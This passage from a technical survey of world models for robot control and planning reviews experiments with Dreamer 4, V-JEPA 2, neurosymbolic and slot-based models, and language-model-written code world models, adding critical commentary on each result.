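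Hafner and colleagues' world model, Dreamer 4, compresses each frame and uses a diffusion transformer to predict the next compressed frame. The agent first learned to copy the recorded players, then improved by reinforcement learning on the model's rollouts. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test games and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and only copied the recordings made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4's own copying policy also did worse than the full agent, so practicing inside the model helped. Hafner and colleagues penalized their agent for straying too far from its copying policy, which probably made it harder for the agent to exploit the model's mistakes, as the agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment had done.

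A person also played Minecraft inside Dreamer 4's world model, which tests the model's answers to many intervention queries in a row. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed only five, partly because the model added large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 has a memory of 9.6 seconds, so it can't be relied on to remember a wall that has been out of view for longer. It also sometimes changed items in the player's inventory.

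With actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, Dreamer 4 achieved 85% of the gain in pixel accuracy that all the actions would have provided. When the researchers supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it achieved 76% of the gain in two other regions that look very different. This is encouraging for robots, since most video comes without recorded actions. But the result may not fully carry over to them, because Minecraft's controls work the same way in every region, whereas the effect of a robot's push depends on the object, such as whether a mug is full or empty.

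### Planning on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested a JEPA on real robots. The researchers trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a separate network to predict the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The combined model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled Franka arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. Given a photograph of the goal, it chose the action whose predicted encoding was closest to the photograph's. After each action, it replanned from a new observation.

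The table compares it with Octo, a policy that copies demonstrations. The researchers trained Octo further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure averages results from the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
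| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo dates from 2024, so these results don't show how V-JEPA 2-AC would compare with newer policies. In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the robot. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the search with Cosmos covered only a tenth as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

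The robots needed considerable help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models looked only one action ahead, and even that prediction didn't have to be very accurate, because a robot that replans after every action can correct errors on the next move. In one reaching task, the action that V-JEPA 2-AC rated best pointed the right way but went only about half as far as it should have.

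### Video generators as a planner's simulator

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, compared many image and video generators by how much they helped simulated robots complete tasks. A base policy proposed several plans, the generator showed what each would look like, and another component chose among them. The robot then acted, looked again and repeated the process. The main comparison produced these results for a base policy built on a vision-language model:

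| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions after exploring (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulate objects with an arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The models helped most when the robot had to predict what it would see from another position. Manipulation also requires predicting contact and how objects move, and there the models added only about four successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. A weaker base policy gained much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only matched the stronger policy without a world model.

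Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. For example, Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, reached a 58.3% success rate on the hidden-object task when they controlled it with text. SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% after further training on recordings of actions and their results. More of this training helped, and so did simulating more futures. SVD's success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the average number of simulations per episode rose from 3 to 11.

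The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The best score on the hidden-object task came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no such training and took only text prompts. The researchers also measured controllability by how closely the predicted frames resembled the real ones, so a high score requires an accurate picture as well as the right response to the action. The results do show that how good a model's video looks is a poor predictor of how useful the model is for planning.

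### How small errors grow

Robots that plan with these models look again and replan often, partly because long rollouts become unreliable. Suppose a model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After H steps the total error can be as large as

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

A world model's small errors at each step can build up over many steps, which engineers call *compounding error*. The total depends on L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. If the model adds 1 mm of error at each of 30 steps, the total is at most about 1 cm when L = 0.9, as for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, and at most 3 cm when L = 1. When L = 1.1, as for a pole balanced on its end, the total can reach 16 cm, because a pole predicted to lean slightly too far is also predicted to fall too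 fast. Two models that are equally accurate over one step can differ greatly in accuracy after 30.

Training often makes errors build up faster. A network trained only on encodings of real observations doesn't learn to work from its own slightly wrong predictions, which replace those observations later in a rollout. Assran and colleagues therefore also trained V-JEPA 2-AC on two-step rollouts. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames that Dreamer 4 takes in, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them. They also found that errors build up less if the network predicts the clean frame itself, rather than the difference between the frame and the noise it started from.

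Model-predictive control limits compounding error by starting each search from a new observation. This helps the robot but makes the model harder to judge, since frequent corrections can make a poor model look good.

### High rewards with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested rollouts without these corrections. Their measure, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), applies the equation in their definition of faithfulness over many steps. They encode the start of an episode, let the model predict H steps ahead using the recorded actions, and compare the prediction with the encoding of what really happened. Their formula simplifies to

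$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

where z is the actual encoding in episode e, ẑ is the predicted one, and z̄ is the average over all episodes. A perfect model scores 100%. A model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0%, and worse models have negative scores.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simulated tasks with no randomness. In Pendulum, the agent swings a hanging pole upright. In CartPole, it does the same by moving the cart that holds the pole, and in Reacher, it touches a target with the tip of a two-jointed arm. Three to six numbers fully describe each system's state. For each model and task, they trained four copies on the true state, each from a different random starting point, and four more on pixels. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes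 of random actions per task.

On average, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from pixels even though their rollouts were poor. The table gives LRC after ten steps in CartPole. The last column is from a follow-up test in which the encoder also received the true velocities of the cart and pole.

| Model | True state as input | Pixels | Pixels and true velocities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
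| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may have found task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks might store predictive information that the transition function lacks. The second explanation would fit the work of Letcher and colleagues, who recovered accurate dynamics from Q-values.

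LeWM had to plan with its model, without a trained policy to compensate for bad predictions. In CartPole it earned an average reward of 757 from the true state but only 151 from pixels, despite an LRC of 96.7% after ten steps. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps (the paper equates 30 steps to 0.6 seconds in one place and 0.3 in another), so LeWM's accuracy over ten steps is a poor guide to whether it can plan the whole swing.

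The comparison isn't entirely even, because half of LeWM's training episodes used random actions like those in the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task. Their models may be more accurate in the situations that their controllers usually reach. But unfamiliar actions can't fully explain the difference in scores, because TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% on the same kind of test when it trained on the true state.

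Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that every latent world model fails this way, and they leave open what happens in random or much more complex environments.

### Missing information, bad representations and bad dynamics

A rollout can go wrong because the input lacks a relevant fact, the encoder fails to represent it properly, or the transition function handles it incorrectly. Each problem needs a different remedy. If the input doesn't reveal a mug's weight, the robot needs a test push rather than more training. If the input already includes a push and the network still can't represent the weight, it needs a better encoder. If the network represents the weight but wrongly predicts how far the mug will move, its transition function needs more or better training.

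In CartPole, a model can fail to capture velocity because its input lacks the information, rather than because it represents the information badly. A single frame shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. With one frame as input, probes on TD-MPC2 and LeWM predicted velocity no better than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. With three frames, which do contain this information, the probes' error fell to about a tenth of the control's. Adding the true velocities reduced it to 1–2% and improved both models' rollouts. However, LeWM's reward rose only from 151 to 178, and DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, perhaps because the velocities reached its encoder but not the part that predicts the next state.

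To test representation separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with scrambled versions of the true state, so that no information was missing. They passed CartPole's five numbers through up to three layers of a reversible nonlinear function. LeWM's LRC and reward fell as they added layers, and LeWM could solve the task with one layer but not with two. Small errors in the representation made a large difference, since the error in reading positions was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two.

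They also planned with the true CartPole simulator instead of the learned model, adding errors on purpose. When they added noise to the transitions, probes could still read the state perfectly, but the reward fell. When they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed, but the reward could stay high. So a successful probe can't rule out bad dynamics, and a low LRC doesn't always mean the agent will fail.

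### Identical scenes with different physics

Thorpe and colleagues focus on physical information that video doesn't show. They built simulated scenes that look almost the same but have different hidden physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks, which may be as light as wood or as heavy as steel. In others, a robot pushes a wall with more or less friction under it, or pours a liquid as thin as water or as thick as honey. They argue that training on more video won't supply this information, because the same footage can fit several physical systems that respond differently to an action. They accept that a model could tell these systems apart using well-chosen interactions or strong prior knowledge of physics.

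Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested video generation with LTX-2, which led a ranking of open-weight video models in April 2026. They gave it the opening frame of a scene and a description of what should happen. In one scene, a ball should have knocked over a cup of water, but the ball and cup moved incorrectly after contact and the water behaved inconsistently. In another, the ball didn't make realistic contact with two walls of jelly. Because the prompts described the correct outcome, hidden physical properties can't fully explain these failures. The failures suggest that the model's dynamics are wrong, though two scenes are too few to measure how often this happens. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also cite *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed and colleagues, 2026), which found that video models with realistic-looking output violate basic physical principles.

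Thorpe and colleagues then had V-JEPA 2-AC plan how to push a wall and ran its plans in a physics simulator. The plans got the general motion right when the push was high on the wall, but they didn't reliably adapt when the wall behaved like concrete. The planner chooses actions that make the scene resemble the goal image, and that objective doesn't include the wall's weight or friction. This is a weakness, but the experiment was also a difficult test for the model, which was trained on recordings of a real arm and is sensitive to camera position.

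GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly, for example that honey would slosh less than water. It was less reliable about whether a particular cup would tip over, and often answered that it might. Thorpe and colleagues count this as a shortcoming, but that answer may have been right, because the prompts gave the ball's material but omitted some of the quantities that determine the outcome, such as the friction under the cup.

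One proposal is to build a separate model for each question, using the simplest abstraction sufficient to answer it. Such a model is called *physically viable*. A robot that has to move through a room may need only a map of free space, while one that has to pour half a glass also needs the shape of the glass and the viscosity of the liquid. A more detailed model isn't necessarily better, because someone has to estimate and check every extra quantity.

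In the pouring demonstration, a simulated robot first does a standard test pour. A search procedure then runs simulations with different viscosities and compares them with the test pour by how much liquid reaches the jar, stays in the glass and spills, and by when the first drops arrive. The robot takes the best-matching viscosity as its estimate and uses it to decide how long to tilt the glass. If several viscosities fit and would require different pours, the robot should keep watching the liquid level and stop pouring when the level reaches the target.

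Thorpe and colleagues want software to choose the variables and equations for each new question, which they acknowledge is still an open problem. In the pouring demonstration, people had already chosen viscosity as the quantity to estimate.

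## World models whose internal variables have a stated meaning

Engineers can also choose the quantities before training and make the network's encoder output them. For the mug, these might be a position p, a velocity v and a mass m. The most direct way to train such an encoder is to measure the three quantities while recording the images, and to add a penalty for getting them wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat x - x \rVert^2 + \lambda\left[(\hat p - p)^2 + (\hat v - v)^2 + (\hat m - m)^2\right]$$

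Here x is the camera image, hats mark the network's outputs, and λ sets how much weight the labels get. To estimate v and m correctly, the encoder needs several frames that include a shove.

### Four principles for physical variables

Peper and colleagues propose four principles for building models like this.

First, the latent state should have a separate part for each kind of information, each with its own encoder. In their example of a car, one part represents the car's own physics, another its interactions with other drivers, and a third whatever else matters. In the kitchen, p, v and m would go in the first part, and the pattern on the counter in the third.

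Second, the variables should change when the things they stand for change, and otherwise stay the same. If f is a change to the image and g is the matching change to the latent state, training should enforce

$$\mathrm{enc}(f(x)) = g(\mathrm{enc}(x))$$

Shifting the mug 10 cm to the right in the image should add 10 to its position p and leave its velocity v and mass m unchanged. Recoloring the mug should change none of them. An engineer can make these edits without measuring anything, and recoloring would help prevent the "mass" variable from depending on how red the mug is. Someone still has to decide which changes are irrelevant. For example, a cloudy sky may not matter to a car's usual controller but may matter to a backup controller for bad weather.

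Third, training should use whatever labels are available, including rough ones. The engineer can estimate unmeasured velocity from successive positions. A mug's unknown mass can be inferred from the rule that a soft shove moves it 20/m² cm, so a mug that stops after 5 cm must have m = 2. When position labels are noisy, training can penalize (p_t − 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2})², which is zero at constant speed. This smooths out the noise, but it also penalizes correct positions when a mug stops abruptly against the glass.

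Fourth, the model should generate each part of an image with a separate decoder, such as one for the mug and one for the counter. Small decoders should be easier to verify, and if their inputs are physical quantities, the guarantees will apply to physical objects.

Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each of the first three principles reduced errors in the predicted physical states, with separate encoders helping most over longer horizons. But the baseline also had labeled variables, so these experiments don't show whether a model with labeled variables predicts better or worse than a black box.

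Peper and colleagues applied the fourth principle by splitting the decoder in three. This cut the number of parameters by 28% for the pole and 78% for the spacecraft, but raised the squared error in the images by 81% and 63%. They call the quality comparable. That seems generous for the spacecraft, where a standard measure of image similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.63 (1 means identical), even though the split decoders received the exact physical state as input.

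### Separate variables for each object

The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) contrasts models that encode a whole scene as one latent state with *object-centered* models, which give each object its own variables. An object-centered kitchen model would have one list of numbers for the mug and another for the glass. It could apply what it learned about sliding mugs to a scene with an extra mug.

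*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) divides each image among four *slots*, each a list of 128 numbers. The slots compete for regions of the image, so the more of a mug one slot represents, the less of it the others do. A decoder draws a picture from each slot, with a mask showing where that object belongs. The model is trained to make the combined pictures match the original image, which requires no object labels. A transformer predicts the next slots from the current ones and the action. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal into slots, pairs each predicted slot with the goal slot it matches best, and adjusts the actions to reduce the differences.

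The masks show which object each slot represents, but the 128 numbers have no stated meaning. An engineer could find the mug's slot without knowing which numbers, if any, encode its mass.

The table gives success rates on four simulated robot tasks, with 50 episodes for each.

| Task | Full system | Without object slots | Copying policy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button | 64% | 62% | 64% |
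| Pull a lever | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Stack blocks | 42% | 20% | 36% |
| Fit a square nut onto a peg | 22% | 4% | 18% |

Slots made a large difference on the two harder tasks. The last column shows results for a policy that takes the slots as input and copies expert demonstrations without planning. Planning with the world model achieved only three more successes in 50 than this policy for stacking and two more for the nut, so the slots may have helped mainly by giving the policy better input.

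Slots also make planning faster. Slot-MPC represents a scene with 512 numbers and plans a step in under half a second, while DINO-WM uses about 75,000 numbers and takes more than 140 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from a different search method. DINO-WM didn't complete any of the tasks in these tests.

### Concept-Grounded World Models

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) name every variable in the latent state and write the rules that update it. Their Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM) is *neurosymbolic*, meaning that it combines a neural network with logical rules.

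One test game, Two Rooms, has a grid of 9 × 15 cells. The agent has to step on a button to open a door, go through to the other room and reach a goal, without touching lava. The six concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. The encoder, a small CNN, takes an image of the grid and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1 for each concept in each cell, 810 values in total. The value called wall₁,₃, for example, should be 1 if there is a wall in row 1, column 3.

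The transition function has nothing to learn, because people wrote it in temporal logic. One rule is

$$(\text{agent}_{1,2} \land \text{right} \land \lnot\,\text{wall}_{1,3}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{agent}_{1,3}$$

where X means "at the next step". If the agent is in cell 1,2 and moves right, and there is no wall in cell 1,3, then the agent will be in cell 1,3. To apply this to truth values between 0 and 1, the system replaces "not a" with 1 − a and "a and b" with a × b. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for agent₁,₂ and 0.1 for wall₁,₃, and the action is definitely "right". The next value of agent₁,₃ is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the encoder outputs only correct 0s and 1s, the prediction is exact, and errors don't build up however long the rollout.

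### Learning the concepts from a few labels

Each recorded game of Two Rooms has three yes-or-no labels for the whole game and none for individual cells. The labels record whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava, and whether the door ever opened. Training adjusts the encoder until its truth values agree with these labels and with 16 constraints, such as "there is exactly one agent". Training also requires the state that the rules predict from one image to match the encoding of the next image. This helps identify the agent, because the agent is what moves according to the recorded actions.

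Another constraint locates walls. If the agent is in cell 1,2, moves right and is still in cell 1,2, then cell 1,3 contains a wall. Let A be the truth value of the "if" part, called the *antecedent*, and B the truth value of "cell 1,3 contains a wall". The truth value of the whole constraint is

$$1 - A(1 - B)$$

With A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, this is 0.28. Training can raise it by increasing B, which amounts to learning where the wall is, or by decreasing A, which amounts to predicting that the agent was never in cell 1,2. Training changes each value in proportion to its *gradient*, which is how fast the result rises as that value increases. The gradient is 0.9 for B and −0.8 for A, so the push toward the wrong solution is almost as strong as the push toward the right one. An encoder that finds no agent in any cell satisfies every constraint of this form without locating a single wall. *Differentiable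 Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this failure a "constraint satisfaction shortcut". The constraint that there is exactly one agent rules this solution out, but training can still get stuck there.

Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient into the antecedent, A. They treat A as a constant when computing updates for this constraint, so evidence about the agent can change the model's estimate of the wall, but not the reverse. The encoder has to learn the agent's position from other parts of training.

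They measured the encoder's accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the encoder finds every instance of a concept and raises no false alarms. In Two Rooms, the score was 1.00 with 200 training games and 0.98 with 50. Without the blocking, it was 0.25 even with 3,200 games.

### Planning by raising a truth value

To plan, a CGWM encodes only the first image. The plan starts as a table of random numbers, with a row for each of up to 40 moves and a column for each of the four directions. The rules use this table to compute truth values for every later state, and then a truth value for the goal, "the agent eventually reaches the goal cell". *Gradient ascent* repeatedly makes the small changes to the numbers that raise the goal's truth value fastest. The system improves 128 plans in parallel for 300 steps, keeps the best one, and takes the direction with the highest value at each move. Since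 touching lava ends the game, any plan that reaches the goal also avoids the lava.

Planning worked better when the system used the smaller of two truth values for "and" and the larger for "or", with some random noise. This arithmetic failed badly during training, probably because only the smaller value receives a gradient.

The researchers compared their system with LeWM, the JEPA from the last section, on Two Rooms and on Ice Slider, a puzzle in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge of the grid.

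| Test | CGWM | LeWM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Rooms with a button and door but no lava | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with lava and a changed door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, shortest possible plan | 100.0% | 3.6% |

The comparison heavily favors CGWM, which was given complete and correct rules, while LeWM had to learn how the games work from recordings. The changed door adds to this advantage. Once the agent presses the button, the door opens and closes at alternate steps and crushes anyone standing in it. The researchers gave CGWM new rules for the door but didn't retrain LeWM, which had never encountered such a door. The result shows how useful it is to be able to replace a rule, but it provides little evidence about how well LeWM learns.

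Andreoni and colleagues gave LeWM some advantages, including a reward signal at every frame, about four times as many training steps, and a fresh image every five moves. A linear probe recovered the concepts from LeWM's encoding of a single image as accurately as CGWM produced them. But after 40 predicted steps in Two Rooms, the probe's F1 score for the agent and door had fallen from 1.00 to 0.86.

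CGWM needed three labels per game, whereas that probe needed labels for every cell. This label efficiency is more impressive than the planning scores. CGWM also beat NeSy-MM, an earlier neurosymbolic model that is more comparable to it and had an F1 score of 0.78 with the same rules and labels.

The planning method is less important here because ordinary search can solve these puzzles, given correct rules and a correct first state. The researchers used breadth-first search to find the length of the shortest Ice Slider plans. They chose gradient ascent for planning because they hope to extend it to models that combine concepts with continuous variables.

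### Who chooses the concepts

Someone had to write six concepts, 16 constraints and a full set of transition rules for a simple game on a grid of known size. A model of a kitchen would need far more. Peper and colleagues accept that a human expert has to choose the variables, and they suggest asking large language models for candidate rules and checking them against data before training. Language models can also write the rules as program code.

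Reusing the concepts spreads the work they require over several tasks. Andreoni and colleagues trained one encoder on the hardest standard version of Two Rooms and reused it for the easier versions, the version with the changed door, and a version with three times as much lava. The agent solved 88.4% of the games in the version with more lava. This works as long as the new task needs no new concepts.

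If someone spills oil on the counter and the robot's CGWM has no variable for friction, the model has nowhere to record the oil. More training wouldn't help, because its transition function has no adjustable parameters. But an engineer who saw the mug slide too far could still find the rule that produced the wrong prediction.

Peper and colleagues would allow unlabeled numbers alongside the named ones. These could represent the oil, but they could also hold a second copy of the mug's mass. If the model used that copy, correcting m would have no effect.

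### Reasoning shortcuts

A neurosymbolic model takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it gives correct answers that comply with its rules but attaches its concepts to the wrong things (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*).

The main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Training checks only whether the car stops, and a network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still stops exactly when it should. The rule is correct, and more data can't help, because this network and one that identifies both correctly give the same answer for every combination of pedestrians and lights.

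The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. If engineers put the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when pedestrians are in the road. The car's explanations are also wrong, since it reports a red light when it has stopped for a person. Even a formal proof that the car stops for every "pedestrian" would only show that it stops for red lights.

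CGWM's F1 scores show that its rules and labels were enough to prevent shortcuts in two games. The researchers could check this because the games supplied the true state of every cell. They warn that less complete rules could allow shortcuts.

Engineers can look for possible shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a program that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. In their example, a network has to recognize the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and knows only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. If each digit appears once, eight assignments fit. Labeling one image as 1 leaves two of them, and labeling an image from the other pair leaves only the right one. (The paper gives four after the first label, which is correct only if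 two images can share a digit.)

In favorable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, people have to label every ambiguous item. The check is coNP-complete, so it may be impractical for large sets of rules.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest training several networks and comparing their concepts. If the networks answer equally well but label different objects as pedestrians, the rules and data don't determine what "pedestrian" means. Agreement is weaker evidence that the meaning is determined, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. Labeling the concepts directly, as Peper and colleagues do with physical measurements, removes this ambiguity but takes more work.

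### Continuous and hidden quantities

CGWMs currently require the rules to be deterministic and every concept to be visible in a single image. Their encoder also processes each cell separately, which works in games where every object fits into one cell. A real mug can sit anywhere on the counter, partly hidden behind the glass. Peper and colleagues' approach suits the kitchen better in this respect, because it represents position and velocity as ordinary numbers.

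Hidden facts are harder to add, because a truth value isn't a probability. Suppose the lid is on and the encoder outputs 0.5 for "full". Under the multiplication rule, "full and not full" gets a truth value of 0.25, although it can't be true. After a soft shove, the rules would give 0.5 to "the mug is at 5 cm" and 0.5 to "the mug is at 20 cm", and therefore 0.25 to the mug being in both places at once. A belief state avoids this by treating the two places as mutually exclusive.

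NeSy-MM comes closer to keeping a belief state. It samples 100 definite states from its encoder's output and applies the rules to each one, so within any one sample, a mug that starts in a single location would always have a single location. Andreoni and colleagues tested both systems only on games with nothing hidden.

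## World models written as programs and planning rules

People wrote every rule in CGWM by hand, but a language model can also write a world model as an executable program, called a *code world model*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts code world models with systems like WebDreamer, in which the language model itself predicts the result of each action. A finished code world model runs without calling the language model.

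### Propose, test, repair

Suppose the mug is in a locked cupboard, and the kitchen robot has recorded what happened when it tried various actions. A language model receives the recordings and proposes a transition function:

```
next_state(s, action):
    if action == "take key" and s.hand == "empty":
        s.hand = "key"
    if action == "put down key" and s.hand == "key":
        s.hand = "empty"
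    if action == "open door":
        s.door = "open"
    if action == "take mug" and s.door == "open" and s.hand == "empty":
        s.hand = "mug"
    return s
```

A test program runs this function on every recorded state and action and compares the results with what really happened. In one recording, the robot pulled at the door with an empty hand and the door stayed locked, but the function predicts an open door. The test program reports this mismatch to the language model, which repairs one line:

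```
    if action == "open door" and s.hand == "key":
```

If the function now passes every test, a planner can use it to find a sequence of actions that gets the mug: take the key, open the door, put down the key, take the mug.

The recordings don't fully justify this repair. If the robot has tried the door only empty-handed and with the key, the recordings fit equally well with a rule that the door opens when the robot is holding any object, such as a spoon. The language model probably chooses the key because its training text contains a lot about keys. This background knowledge is a large part of why the method needs so little data.

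*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that used a loop like this to learn simple grid games and planning tasks. The agent also looks for a program that allows some plan to earn a reward, a requirement called optimism, so that it has something to try. Without this requirement, a robot that has only found the door locked could write a program in which the door never opens, and that program would fit all the data. WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

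### Hundreds of small programs

A single program becomes hard to write and repair as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Their system multiplies the programs' predictions together:

$$P(o' \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

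Here h is the history of observations and actions, o′ is the next observation, p_i is the prediction of program i, and θ_i is its weight. Each program outputs a single value, and the system spreads a little probability over the alternatives. A program whose condition isn't met assigns every value the same probability, so it has no effect.

Suppose a soft shove sends a mug straight toward a glass 12 cm away, and the mug can stop after 5, 12 or 20 cm. One program, with weight 1, predicts that a soft shove moves a mug 20 cm. Another, with weight 2, predicts that a mug stops when it hits a glass. Each program assigns 80% probability to its own prediction and 10% to each of the other two distances. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for 12 cm, 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for 20 cm, and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for 5 cm. Rescaled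 to add up to 1, these become 88%, 11% and 1%.

PoE-World weights its programs to make the recorded observations as probable as possible and deletes those with very low weights, so it can discard a bad rule without rewriting the rest. WorldCoder has no such method, and its model of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

The product can also represent randomness. If one program predicts 5 cm and another predicts 20 cm with the same weight, each outcome gets a probability of 47%. However, PoE-World predicts each feature of each object independently. If it made this prediction separately for a mug and its lid, it would put them in different places more than half the time. The system therefore learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes.

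Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games and on altered versions of them with added or rearranged objects. PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. The table compares it with WorldCoder, which had the same amount of experience, and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no world model.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
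| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong game ends at 21 points, so PoE-World still lost by about 21 to 9. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means collecting one key. No other agent managed this, but PoE-World's plans succeeded in only five of nine tries. Without the constraints, they succeeded in two of nine, although the share of observations predicted exactly right barely changed (30% compared with 31%). Nine tries are too few to be confident about the difference in success rates.

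### Dice and hidden cards

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that model ten two-player games (*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, 2025). Four of the games were invented for the paper, so Gemini couldn't have seen code for them. For each game, Gemini received the rules in words and recordings of five matches played at random. The system turned each recorded move into tests of the next state, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player sees. To choose moves, the agent ran Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

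All the functions in these programs are deterministic. Random events, such as dice rolls and card deals, are moves made by an extra player called *chance*. When a recording includes chance's moves, each test has a single right answer.

For games with hidden cards, Gemini also writes an *inference function*, which takes what a player has seen and proposes a complete history that could explain it. The system runs the game program on this history and checks that it reproduces the player's observations. This check shows that the history is possible, but not that it is likely. In the kitchen, a mug that stops at 5 cm after a soft shove is probably full, but it could be empty and on a sticky patch. An inference function that always proposed the sticky patch would pass the check every time.

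The table shows accuracy on new games, when the recordings used for training revealed the hidden cards.

| Game | Next state correct | Inferred history fits | Calls to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of War (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Gemini never got gin rummy's complicated, multi-stage scoring procedure right. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table.) When the recordings left out the hidden cards, the inference functions did worse, falling to 67% in Bargaining and 10% in gin rummy.

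In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as one that searched the real game's code. In nine of the ten games, it beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The same language model therefore usually played better by writing a simulator for a search algorithm than by choosing moves itself. The gin rummy result is weak evidence, though, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a legal move in time.

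### Planning rules

Searching through individual movements is slow when a task takes hundreds of them. Planning rules describe larger steps. A standard language for them is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Like Shakey's planner STRIPS, it describes an action by its precondition (what must be true beforehand) and its effect (what the action makes true or false). A PDDL rule for the cupboard could be:

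```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (fits ?k ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect (and (open ?d) (not (locked ?d))))
```

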